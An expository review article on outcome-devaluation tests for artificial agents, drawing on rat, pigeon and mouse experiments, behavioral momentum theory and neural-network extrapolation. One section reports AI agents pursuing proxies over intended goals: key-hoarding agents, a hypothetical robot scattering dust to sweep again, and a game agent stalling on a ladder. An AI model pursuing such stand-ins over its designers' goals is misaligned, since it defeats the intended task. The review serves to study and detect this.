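# Generalization decrement in devaluation tests of artificial agents

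## What a devaluation test asks of an artificial agent

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from animal psychology for finding out why an animal performs a learned action. An experimenter trains the animal to work for an outcome, usually food, then makes that outcome less valuable to it and watches whether it keeps working. If the animal works less because the food has lost value, its action shows value sensitivity. If it keeps working as before, something other than the food's current value is driving the action, and the usual explanation is habit.

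Researchers can run the same procedure on an artificial agent, meaning a program that picks one action after another. The agent may be a neural network that has learned from rewards (reinforcement learning) or a language model connected to tools. The result is hard to interpret because an agent may also slow down when the test merely looks unlike its training.

An agent might be trained in a maze with keys and a locked door. Opening the door uses up a key and gives one point of reward, while picking up a key gives none. After enough training, the agent runs from key to door without wasted steps, but an observer can't tell why it collects keys. It may collect them because they open the door, or training may have left it drawn to keys themselves, which did no harm while every key was useful. A devaluation test makes the keys useless. The agent should then leave them if it collected them for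 the door, and keep picking them up if it is drawn to keys.

### From the lever to the key

The standard test has three phases: training, devaluation and test. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. In the devaluation phase, one group acquired an aversion to the food earned by pressing the lever, while a control group acquired an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the experimenters created these aversions by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In the test, the rats could press the lever but received no food. Rats with an aversion to the earned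 food pressed less than the controls.

Illness had never followed a lever press, so to press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant. The control group had also eaten both foods and acquired an aversion, so a general effect of having been sick cannot explain the difference between the groups. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

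The test withholds food because delivering the devalued food would punish each press, and punishment can suppress even an automatic response. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* gives an example. Devaluation did not reduce some rats' pressing as long as no food came, but once presses brought the nauseating food again, the saline-treated rats among them pressed less. An extinction test, in which the action no longer produces its outcome, prevents this new learning, so the animal can rely only on what it learned before the test.

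An action that becomes less frequent in such a test is goal-directed. According to De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the agent must know that the action leads to the outcome, and must be able to evaluate the outcome by its current needs and act on that evaluation. A habit needs neither, because on the usual account, described by Bouton (2021) in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the surroundings trigger the response directly. A rat with a habit therefore keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if offered it. In rats, long training tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same shift in people and failed each time.

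The procedure is easy to express in reinforcement learning terms. In a simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering the food tray. The food's reward then changes to −1 before the test. The maze agent is trained as described above. For devaluation, the experimenter puts the agent, already holding a key, in a small room with the door and lets it open the door repeatedly without reward while it continues to learn. The room has no keys to pick up, so nothing there discourages the agent from picking them up. The experimenter then returns the agent to the maze and counts the keys it collects.

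Switching off learning at that point achieves only part of what extinction achieves for the rat. A network whose memory lasts through the episode, or a language model that can read its own earlier steps, can still adjust to what happens during the test. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, therefore keep the test free of feedback in the devaluation experiment they propose for a language-model agent. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, and then either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

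There are two ways to make a key useless, and they are not equivalent. The experimenter can leave the lock alone and stop the door from paying, which is the closest match to poisoning the rat's food. Or the experimenter can change the lock so that keys open nothing. This devalues the key, if one takes the key as the outcome of the collecting, but it does so by cutting the link between key and door. (Psychologists have a related procedure, contingency degradation, in which the reward keeps arriving whether or not the animal acts; *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* treats it alongside devaluation as the other main test of goal-directed behaviour.)

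Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain why the result can depend on which change the test makes. Some agents store, for each place, a forecast of the places they will reach later, called a successor representation, and keep a separate record of the reward at each place. When the door stops giving a reward, the agent only has to correct one entry in that record, and the value it assigns to the keys falls at once. When the lock changes, the forecast is wrong, and experience at the door alone does not correct the forecasts that start from the keys. Such an agent would pass the test with the worthless door and fail the one with the changed lock, though the keys are equally useless in both. People showed a weaker form of this pattern in an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that the review describes. Participants adapted to both kinds of change but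 did better when only the rewards had changed.

### When a means becomes an end

The maze test checks whether the agent pursues keys as an instrumental goal, because they lead to something else, or as an intrinsic goal, even when they lead to nothing further. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, care about the difference because it is often not visible in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with no other way to light it. A system that maximizes lamp light and a system that maximizes button presses behave identically in this setting. Their behavior differs only when the button stops working or someone finds another switch.

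There are two reasons to expect training to favour the means. Hubinger and colleagues argue that pursuing a reliable stand-in saves a system from working out each time how it leads to reward. In their example, a cleaning robot that has come to optimize how many times it sweeps a dusty floor cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. The means can also occur more often than the end, which gives a learner more to learn from. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that this is why an agent learned to hoard keys, which turned up more often than opened chests, though only opening chests was rewarded.

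The difference is easier to see in some mazes than in others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal, opening chests, with a stand-in that also rewards collecting keys. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals call for nearly the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent pursuing the stand-in makes long detours for keys it may never use. Both studies show that good performance in training is weak evidence about what an agent would do once keys stopped mattering, though neither is a devaluation test, since the chests kept their reward throughout.

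*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small pull toward keys can do the greatest harm possible. Its example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a means with reward −1, and an end with a large reward M. In each step the agent can try to move on or stay. A move from the waiting state succeeds only with a small probability ε. A move from the means leads to the end, and after the end the agent returns to the waiting state.

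When M is 100 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, almost all of it from rare visits to the end. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, and no policy does worse. If the reward function is slightly wrong and credits the means with M/20, which is 5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step. Moving on appears to earn only about 1.03, because each visit to the end requires a long wait. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward therefore stays at the means permanently and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

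The value of a state is the reward expected to follow from it, relative to the long-run average. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, up to rescaling, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, with β above zero. They prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble elsewhere when rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in valuable but unrewarding states. They point to an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function learned from people. It climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

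This result concerns a faulty reward function, not the goals a network learns from a correct one. The arithmetic applies to a trained agent only if it chooses as though keys carried some reward of their own, which is what a devaluation test is meant to find out. But the result does raise the standard for the test. If a slight preference for keys can be ruinous in the wrong environment, experimenters need to know what caused any large drop in key collecting and how much of the behavior remains.

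### When the test looks different

Generalization decrement is a fall in a learned response that occurs because the test situation differs from the training situation. It can occur even when the value of the reward has not changed. *Searching for nothing* cites a study in which pigeons learned to respond to a 1000-hertz tone for food, then responded less the further the tone was from 1000 hertz. This decline gives no reason to think the birds had lost interest in food.

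In machine learning, an input is called out of distribution when it is unlike the inputs on which a network was trained. Such an input does not always cause generalization decrement, which is a weakening of the response. The network may handle the unfamiliar input well, or respond to it more than before.

In the maze, three parts of what the agent receives can change:

- Observations change if the experimenter removes the door from the picture, or if unused keys pile up in an inventory that was nearly always empty during training.
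- Reward signals change when the points stop arriving, which an agent can detect if it takes its latest reward as an input. The extinction test itself makes this change.
- Episode structure changes if opening the door used to end the run. With nothing to open, the agent wanders on until time runs out, through situations that training had always cut short.

Together with any instructions the agent is given, these make up the test context.

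Generalization decrement is a greater problem in tests of artificial agents than in tests of rats. A rat remembers its aversion to the devalued outcome, so the test box can look just as it did before. A network whose weights are fixed and whose memory is cleared between runs carries nothing from one run to the next. The experimenter can signal that keys are useless only by changing the network's inputs, so the maze looks different when the value of the keys changes.

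Suppose an agent picked up nine keys in ten during training but picks up only three in ten at test, in an altered maze. The agent may have pursued keys only as a means, or the unfamiliar maze may have disrupted its behavior. In the second case, its tendency to pursue keys is intact and will return in any maze that looks familiar, so interpreting the drop as value sensitivity gives false reassurance. A matched-context control checks for this by placing a copy of the agent in the same altered maze without the devaluation. If the copy also picks up only three keys in ten, the drop is not evidence of value sensitivity.

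The opposite mistake is to infer an intrinsic goal or a habit from an agent's continued collecting when the loss of value never carried into the test. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has happened in research on people. In earlier experiments, participants ate a snack until they were full and then mostly went on pressing a key for it, which two research teams took as a sign of rapidly formed habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues instead told 107 students that one of two treasures they had been earning would now cost them money, and 71 of them clearly cut back. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued treasure as less unpleasant. That correlation was modest (0.32), and the money and snack procedures differ in more than the strength of the devaluation, but the team found weaker correlations of the same kind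 when they reanalysed data from two of the snack studies.

A devaluation test is especially hard to interpret for the key, because the key comes early in the chain. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water, then made them ill once. In the extinction test the next day, the rats performed less of the second action, the one closest to the sugar, but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, some rats tasted the sugar again before the test, and these rats performed less of the first action too. Someone who measured only the first action, in rats that had not tasted the sugar again, might have concluded that the rats valued that action for itself.

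Collecting keys is a first action of this sort, so an agent that still collects them may not yet have connected them with the worthless door. In the amphetamine experiment, the rats kept pressing the lever but visited the food tray less, which showed that the food had lost its value for them. The corresponding check in the maze is whether the agent still goes to the door once it has a key.

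## Animal experiments on changed test contexts

In animal experiments, changing the context usually means moving the animal to another box. In *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, a master's thesis from Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont, Steinfeld (2019) used sets of chambers with the same lever, food cup and pellets. One set smelled of vinegar and had a floor of alternating thick and thin bars. Another smelled of Vicks VapoRub and had even bars and a green stripe on one wall.

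Rats often press a lever less after being moved to a new chamber. Bouton, Todd and León, in *Contextual Control of Discriminated Operant Behavior*, found this drop even when the rats knew both chambers equally well, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain it. Pavlovian responses, such as freezing at a tone that signals a shock, usually transfer well to a new chamber. Generalization decrement therefore tends to be larger for actions that earn a reward, which devaluation tests measure.

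### Which part of responding falls

Thrailkill and Bouton (2015) asked whether the drop affects goal-directed actions and habits alike. In the experiment that Steinfeld describes most fully, rats received moderate or extensive training to press a lever for food. Half the rats at each training level then received the food paired with injections that made them ill, which gave them an aversion to it. The controls received the same food and injections at separate times. Every rat then had two extinction tests, one in the training chamber and one in a chamber it had visited but where it had never pressed a lever.

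All the groups pressed less in the other chamber. Among the moderately trained rats, those with the aversion pressed less than the controls, and the gap was the same size in both chambers. Among the extensively trained rats, there was no gap in either chamber.

Invented numbers can illustrate Thrailkill and Bouton's conclusion. Suppose that moderately trained controls press 20 times a minute in the training chamber and rats with the aversion press 12 times. In the other chamber the rates fall to 14 and 6, so the gap is 8 presses a minute in both chambers. Thrailkill and Bouton took this gap as a measure of goal-directed control and the pressing that survives devaluation as habit. On that reading, changing chambers reduced habitual pressing by 6 presses a minute and left goal-directed pressing unchanged.

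This conclusion assumes that the two parts add together, as they do in a theory of Anthony Dickinson's that Steinfeld describes. With the same invented numbers, devaluation removes 40% of pressing in the training chamber and 57% in the other one, so its proportional effect is larger after the move. The experiment shows that value sensitivity survived the move, but whether it stayed the same or grew depends on whether the drop in pressing is measured in absolute or proportional terms.

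The comparison has to stay within one chamber. Comparing rats with the aversion in the new chamber (6 presses) to controls in the old one (20) would attribute the whole difference of 14 presses to the loss of value, when 6 presses of it were due to the move.

### Habits that become goal-directed elsewhere

Changing the chamber can also alter value sensitivity itself. Steinfeld trained 16 rats to press a lever in two chambers. The rats had 3 sessions in the first chamber, an amount of training that normally produces a goal-directed action, and then 12 sessions in the second, an amount that normally produces a habit. Half the rats acquired an aversion to the pellets, and Steinfeld then tested the rats in both chambers, excluding one that pressed unusually often.

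In the first chamber, rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls by 1.23 standard deviations (p = 0.034, so a gap at least this large would occur in about 3 experiments in 100 if devaluation had no effect). In the second chamber, the gap was 0.63 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The same rats seemed to press for the food in the first chamber and out of habit in the second.

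A larger experiment, with 48 rats, added a third chamber in which the rats had never pressed. The gap was 1.06 standard deviations in both this chamber and the chamber of early training, and again it was not significant in the habit chamber. For the gap to appear, the rats apparently only had to leave the chamber where pressing had become a habit, and did not need to return to the one where they had first learned it.

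The statistical evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. A significant gap in one chamber and a non-significant gap in another do not establish that the two gaps differ. Steinfeld tested that difference, and it was not significant in either experiment. In the larger experiment, rats with the aversion also tended to press less in the habit chamber (p = 0.094).

Another of Steinfeld's experiments gives clearer support for the idea that a new place restores goal-directed control. Sixteen rats had all 12 training sessions in one chamber, then had sessions without food in a second chamber. On the first day there, rats with the aversion pressed much less than the controls (p < 0.001), although their training should have produced a habit. On the second day the gap was no longer significant, partly because the rats with the aversion had started to press more. When Steinfeld returned the rats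 to the training chamber, there was no gap. The first day's result fits the idea, but the second day's is harder to explain because the chamber was the same on both days.

Steinfeld and Bouton (2020) studied the same question in *Context and renewal of habits and goal-directed actions after extinction*. Bouton reports that whenever they trained a habit in one chamber and withheld food in another, an aversion to the food reduced pressing in the second chamber. Pressing was also goal-directed when they tested it in a third chamber. Thrailkill and Bouton's extensively trained rats were an exception, as their habit weakened in the new chamber but stayed insensitive to the food's value.

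Bouton's explanation is that long practice adds a habit without erasing the earlier knowledge that pressing brings food. The habit becomes active in the surroundings where it formed and suppresses goal-directed control there. In other surroundings it stays inactive, so the earlier knowledge can guide pressing again. Extinction works in a similar way. A rat that stops pressing in one chamber because the food has stopped will often start again in another, which suggests that learning to stop is tied more closely to the place than learning to press.

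Surprise can have the same effect without a change of chamber. In an experiment that Bouton describes, rats that pressed a lever out of habit received an unexpected 30-minute meal of a different food pellet in their home cage just before the test. These rats pressed less if they had an aversion to the lever's food, while rats without the meal pressed just as much with the aversion as without it. In a common version of the devaluation test, the experimenter feeds the animal one food until it is full and uses a meal of a different food as the control. The result complicates this test because the meal itself may change how the animal controls its pressing.

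A place can also indicate which food an action will bring. In an experiment by Trask and Bouton (2014), which Steinfeld summarizes, rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and the pairing was reversed in a second chamber. After the rats acquired an aversion to one food, they avoided whichever action had produced it in the chamber they were in. The value of an action therefore changed with the place, although the food was equally unpleasant in both.

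In a devaluation test, a matched-context control shows only whether behavior depends on the outcome's value in the test context. If rats with an aversion to the food press less than controls in a new chamber, their pressing there depends on the food's value, but it may not have in the old chamber. Similarly, a well-controlled test in an altered maze could show that an agent collects keys only to open the door, even if the same agent collects them regardless in its familiar maze.

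### When the food stops coming

An extinction test can leave the chamber unchanged, but it removes the food and usually the sights and sounds that came with it. Dulaney and Bell (2008), in *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement*, tested whether this change affects responding. Their pigeons pecked for grain under two alternating conditions. Both delivered grain every three minutes on average, but one gave 2 seconds of access to the food hopper and the other gave 8. Dulaney and Bell then stopped the food for all the birds, but the hopper and its light kept operating for one group and stayed off for the other.

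The birds whose hopper still operated kept pecking longer. Neither group received food, and the food had not lost value for either group, so these factors can't explain the difference. Dulaney and Bell concluded that generalization decrement contributes to the decline in extinction, because the test with the moving hopper looked more like training. However, the hopper and its light had accompanied food many times and may have become mildly rewarding in themselves, in which case the birds were still pecking for a reward. To examine this explanation, Dulaney and Bell also recorded how long the birds kept their heads in the hopper.

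Devalued and control animals normally go through the same extinction test, so generalization decrement should reduce responding in both groups. It can still hide sensitivity to value by leaving too little responding to measure. Steinfeld trained 32 rats for 3 sessions in one chamber, gave half of them an aversion to the food, and then withheld food for 3 sessions in a second chamber. In the first of those sessions, rats with the aversion pressed clearly less than the controls. By the final test, pressing in the second chamber was so low that the groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.155). In the original chamber, pressing recovered, and rats with the aversion again pressed less than the controls (p = 0.004).

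The missing food can also outweigh the effect of devaluation. Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, trained mice to press a lever for sugar water. For some mice the reward followed a random number of presses (a ratio schedule), and for others it followed the first press after a random delay (an interval schedule). The mice received either 3 grams of chow a day (mild restriction) or 2 grams (strong restriction).

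Each mouse then had two ten-minute extinction tests on consecutive days. Before one, it could drink sugar water freely for an hour, which should make sugar water less attractive. Before the other, it could eat chow, which it had never had to work for. About half the mice had the sugar-water test first. The table gives the average presses per minute for the 41 mice in the analysis, grouped by what they had consumed and by test order.

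| Group | Mice | After chow | After sugar water | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval schedule, mild restriction | 8 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Ratio schedule, mild restriction | 10 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Interval schedule, strong restriction | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Ratio schedule, strong restriction | 9 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 7.1 |

No group of mice pressed less after sugar water than after chow. The rate of pressing fell from the first test to the second in every group, and by about half in the strongly restricted groups.

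Chevée and colleagues measured devaluation by dividing the response rate after chow by the sum of the rates after chow and after sugar water. On this index, 0.5 means no effect, and scores closer to 1 mean greater sensitivity to value. Among strongly restricted mice on the interval schedule, the index averaged 0.66 when the chow test came first and 0.32 when it came second. An experimenter who always ran the chow test first would have concluded that these mice were sensitive to the value of sugar water. With the opposite order, the mice would have seemed to work harder for sugar water after drinking their fill of it.

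The hour of drinking did devalue the drink, at least for consumption. After each test, sixteen mice could choose between the two foods, and they preferred the one they had not just consumed. But an hour of free chow also reduces hunger, so the control condition may have lowered the mice's pressing and hidden some of their sensitivity to the food's value.

Chevée and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the mice learning in the first test that pressing no longer produced a reward. Strictly speaking, that is new learning, not generalization decrement. It affects the result more when an extinction test is longer or repeated more often.

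### Normal pressing without a devaluation effect

The changes of context so far have mostly reduced responding. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, Kendig, Cheung and colleagues (2016) found a change that removed the devaluation effect without affecting how much the rats responded.

Twenty-eight rats first spent seven one-hour sessions in a chamber with Oreos, Pringles and jelly sweets, and seven in a chamber with ordinary chow. The two chambers differed in smell, floor and wall pattern. By the end, the rats consumed about eight times as much energy in the junk-food chamber as in the chow chamber. The researchers then restricted the rats' food and trained them in a third, plain chamber to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar water.

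Before each test, the rats had an hour to fill up on either pellets or sugar water. They then spent ten minutes without levers in one of the three chambers, followed by five minutes with both levers present and no rewards. The analysis covers 26 rats and excludes two that had strongly favored the pellet lever throughout training.

In the plain chamber (p = 0.01) and the chow chamber (p = 0.019), rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had eaten their fill of. In the junk-food chamber, they pressed the two levers about equally (p = 0.576). Total pressing did not differ between chambers. Unlike Steinfeld, Kendig and colleagues found that the devaluation effect differed significantly between chambers (p = 0.033).

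The rats had never seen levers in the chow chamber either, so if an unfamiliar combination of lever and place were enough to abolish the devaluation effect, the effect should have disappeared in both chambers. It disappeared only in the junk-food chamber, so the cause was more likely something about the junk food the rats had eaten there. In a second experiment, the devaluation effect returned in that chamber when the team played a sound that had previously accompanied chow. Further tests confirmed that filling up on a food still made it less attractive to rats in the junk-food chamber, so the food's value had still changed for them, but the change no longer influenced which lever they pressed.

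Other researchers had already found the same pattern with drugs. Rats stopped adjusting to devaluation in chambers where they had earlier received alcohol or methamphetamine, although they were sober during the test and working for food. In the alcohol experiment, the rats adjusted to devaluation again when presses delivered food.

Total responding is therefore a poor guide to whether a new context has disturbed a test. Suppose a copy of the maze agent collects as many keys as usual in an altered maze where the door still gives reward. This rules out a general loss of key collecting, but it doesn't show that the agent can still use what it learned about the door. If the devalued agent also keeps collecting keys, the altered maze may be the reason.

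### An aversion learned somewhere else

The place where devaluation happens also matters. Steinfeld conditioned the rats' aversion in every chamber later used for testing. *Effect of Context on the Instrumental Reinforcer Devaluation Effect Produced by Taste-Aversion Learning* (Bouton and colleagues, 2021) shows why this precaution is necessary. Rats learned to press a lever in one context, then acquired an aversion to the food either there or in a different context. All of them were tested in the context where they had learned to press the lever.

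Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) report in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* that a food aversion reduced lever pressing only when rats had acquired it in the lever chamber. Rats that had acquired it elsewhere pressed as much as controls, for food they would refuse to eat. By the usual criterion, these rats were pressing out of habit. But both groups had learned to press in the same way, so a difference in that learning cannot explain the result. Garrett and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulated agent that has no habits.

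In sign-tracking, a rat approaches and handles a lever that merely signals the arrival of food. An aversion to the food can reduce this behavior, but the reduction depends on whether the rat acquired the aversion in the same context as the test. A mismatch of contexts may be one reason several earlier reports found sign-tracking insensitive to devaluation.

In these cases the action carries over to the test at full strength but the effect of devaluation does not, so the animal appears less sensitive to value than it is. Experimenters usually check that devaluation worked by offering the food afterwards to see whether the animal still eats it. The rats in the 2021 experiment would have passed that check, because they rejected the food while continuing to work for it.

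The maze experiment outlined earlier is open to this problem because the agent learns in a separate room that the door is worthless. If it keeps collecting keys in the maze, it may have an intrinsic goal, or it may have learned only that doors in small rooms give no reward. Checking whether the agent still goes to the door only partly resolves this ambiguity. If it does, it has evidently not carried the lesson over to the maze. But if it avoids the door and still collects keys, the result remains ambiguous, as it was with the rats.

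### Which lessons carry over to artificial agents

The finding that habits weaken in a new place while goal-directed control survives probably depends on how rodent brains work. Steinfeld describes an experiment by Gremel and Costa (2013) in which mice pressed a lever under a ratio schedule in one context and an interval schedule in another. Devaluation reduced their pressing only in the ratio context. Mice with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, were insensitive to devaluation in both contexts, while mice with damage to a neighboring part were sensitive in both. A neural network trained on rewards need not have separate systems for habits and goal-directed control, and if it does, the habit-like system need not be the more fragile one. For example, an agent in an unfamiliar maze might lose its ability to plan but still be attracted to keys.

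We can also infer little about artificial agents in particular from the effects of junk food on rats or of hunger on the decline in the mice's pressing, but the reasoning that exposed these effects still applies. Devaluation tests need a matched-context control whatever the kind of agent. If the agent can learn during the test or remember an earlier one, the order of tests can imitate or hide a devaluation effect. If it learned about the loss of value in one setting, the experimenter has to find out whether that knowledge transfers to the test setting.

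The dispute over habits in people shows how hard it can be to choose between explanations after an experiment is over. Bouton suggests that the long training in the experiments of De Wit and colleagues may have produced habits after all, and that some unidentified feature of the procedure then switched them back to goal-directed actions. In the studies where people mostly kept responding, they may have formed habits quickly, or the devaluation may have been weak, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect. Response counts from a single test context are not enough to decide between these accounts. Testing Bouton's account requires varying the suspected feature of the procedure, and testing that of Vázquez-Millán and colleagues requires strengthening the devaluation while leaving the rest of the test unchanged.

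## What theory and simulation predict when the context changes

The animal experiments show that responding can fall in a changed setting even when the food keeps its value. Formal models offer quantitative explanations of this. One simulation also explains the opposite error, in which an agent keeps working for food it has learned is harmful.

### An equation for extinction

Behavioral momentum theory concerns how long a learned action persists when something disrupts it. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, explain its analogy with physics: the rate of an action corresponds to the velocity of a moving object, and the rate of reward corresponds to its mass. An action that has earned frequent rewards should be hard to stop, as a heavy object is. For extinction, the psychologists Nevin and Grace expressed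 the theory in this equation:

Bₜ / B₀ = 10^(−t(c + dr) / rᵇ)

The left side is the rate of responding at time t in extinction (Bₜ) as a fraction of the rate before extinction (B₀). The other symbols have these meanings:

- t is the time spent in extinction, usually counted in sessions.
- r is the rate of reward during training, in rewards per hour.
- c is the effect of breaking the link between action and reward.
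- d is the strength of generalization decrement, the disruption that comes from the rewards having vanished from the situation. The equation multiplies it by r because frequent rewards leave a bigger gap.
- b sets how far frequent rewards in training protect the action. Researchers often fix it at 0.5, which makes rᵇ the square root of r.

Suppose a rat earned 100 rewards an hour in training, with illustrative values of c = 1, d = 0.001 and b = 0.5. In the fifth session, t(c + dr) is 5 × 1.1 = 5.5. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives 0.55, and 10 to the power −0.55 is 0.28, so the rat presses at 28% of its earlier rate. If d were zero, it would press at 32%. Generalization decrement therefore makes little difference here, but it matters more when rewards were more frequent in training, as the table shows for the same session.

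| Rewards per hour in training | Pressing, full equation | Pressing with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 32% |
| 900 | 48% | 68% |
| 3,600 | 41% | 83% |

Richer training would always make pressing more persistent if there were no generalization decrement, but with it, persistence peaks and then declines. When b is 0.5, the exponent is proportional to c/√r + d√r, which is smallest when r equals c/d, or 1,000 rewards an hour in this example. Above that rate, the added disruption from losing the rewards outweighs the added resistance from training with them. The equation has no term for a change in the food's value, so all of these declines occur at constant value.

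An experimenter can influence c and d separately. If food arrives whether or not the animal responds, the link between responding and food is broken but the food is still there, so only c applies. Making extinction look more like training should reduce d. Dulaney and Bell did this by keeping the food hopper moving without grain, and their pigeons pecked for longer, as predicted.

### When missing rewards are familiar

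The equation accounts for the partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which animals rewarded every time often stop responding sooner once rewards end than animals rewarded only some of the time. For the second group, a stretch without reward resembles training, so the decrement is smaller.

Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, simulated a mechanism for this effect with a neural model that learns to predict both rewards and missing rewards. They applied it to an experiment in which rats heard one of two sounds and then chose between two levers. After one sound, the correct lever always produced food. After the other sound, the other lever was correct but produced food only half the time, so the model linked the prediction of a missing reward to that lever. When the food stopped, the model learned to predict no reward after either sound. That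 prediction still favored the lever that had produced food half the time, which was the correct choice after only one of the sounds.

They also simulated an experiment with people in which both signals called for the same response. Expecting no reward favored the correct response in both cases, and the usual effect did not appear. In this model, a missing reward is a cue like any other, and its effect depends on which actions accompanied it in training. The same could hold for an artificial agent that takes its latest reward as an input. If rewards often failed to arrive in training, an unrewarded test would differ less from what the agent had experienced. If they failed to arrive only in some rooms, the agent might switch during the test to the actions it used to take in those rooms.

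### How well the equation has held up

Dulaney and Bell's pigeons also persisted longer in the condition with 8 seconds of grain than in the one with 2. That fits the theory if a larger meal counts as a richer reward. But *To augment yet not contradict* (2000), a meta-analysis of 45 early studies that varied the amount of reward, concludes that their combined evidence challenges Nevin and Grace's theory, with or without its added terms. It argues that these terms are too ad hoc a way to save the analogy with physics.

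Clinicians have tested other parts of the theory in children who hurt themselves or others. During treatment, a child learns to ask for a toy or for attention, and destructive behavior no longer produces either. A longer version of the equation includes the rewards for asking. These rewards suppress the destructive behavior while they last but also make it more persistent, so it may return when requests go unanswered.

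*Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compiled 24 data sets from this work and analyzed the 21 in which destructive behavior returned to a meaningful degree. Each child experienced two conditions in rooms of different colors. Destructive behavior returned less, relative to its earlier rate, in the condition where it had earned rewards less often before treatment, as the equation predicts for a smaller r. Combining this change with less frequent rewards for asking and a longer treatment also worked well. One boy's destructive behavior returned to 11% of its earlier rate under the combined approach and to 59% in the comparison condition.

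Other predictions have had less support. In *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice*, Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025) report that two studies of longer treatment found minimal differences in relapse, and that a study that varied the reward rate for the alternative behavior found no reliable difference. They also describe a newer rival theory, Resurgence as Choice, in which an individual divides its behavior among actions according to their relative value over time. Mitteer and colleagues did not compare any strategy that varied d alone. The moving-hopper experiment provides stronger evidence that generalization decrement contributes to extinction than the equation provides for the size of that decrement.

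### Drifting toward a constant guess

Artificial networks also show a decrement. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift toward one fixed answer. This answer is close to the best constant guess, the single output that would have given the lowest average error in training without using the input. For a network that labels pictures, the best constant guess is the frequency of each label in the training set. If 30% of the training pictures showed dogs, the network's estimated probability that an unrecognizable picture shows a dog should drift toward 30%. For a network trained to predict a number by minimizing squared error, the best constant guess is the average of the training answers.

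Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. They trained networks on photographs and tested them on noisy versions, sketches or clip art. Other networks met kinds of animals and objects that were missing from training, skin lesions from patients in another country, or blurred faces. The text network read Amazon reviews by users it had not encountered. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the team trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant guess. This held for three ways of measuring error and for two common designs, convolutional networks and transformers. (The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker, because the team kept only test reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network may be less certain about those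 anyway.)

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases. Training fits the weights to a narrow range of patterns. An unfamiliar input produces patterns partly outside this range, so the multiplication shrinks them, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. Near the output, little of the input remains, and the result depends mostly on the biases. When the researchers calculated what a network would produce with no signal reaching its late layers, its output closely matched the best constant guess.

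Later work helps explain why the biases would hold this particular answer. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds that bias terms drive networks toward the average output early in training, before the networks learn to use the details of their inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for tabular foundation models, which receive a table of labeled examples and predict the label of a new row. It shows that these models make the same prediction for all sufficiently unfamiliar rows, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that they give nearly equal weight to every example when processing such a row.

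*Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts this drift with networks whose outputs keep growing linearly as an input moves beyond the training range. Drift is more likely when inputs contain many numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and when the network's design bounds its internal signals or outputs. The difference matters in the maze, where unused keys can pile up in the inventory. If the agent receives its key count as a single number and never held more than one key in training, a count of ten could push its preference for keys to an extreme instead of weakening it.

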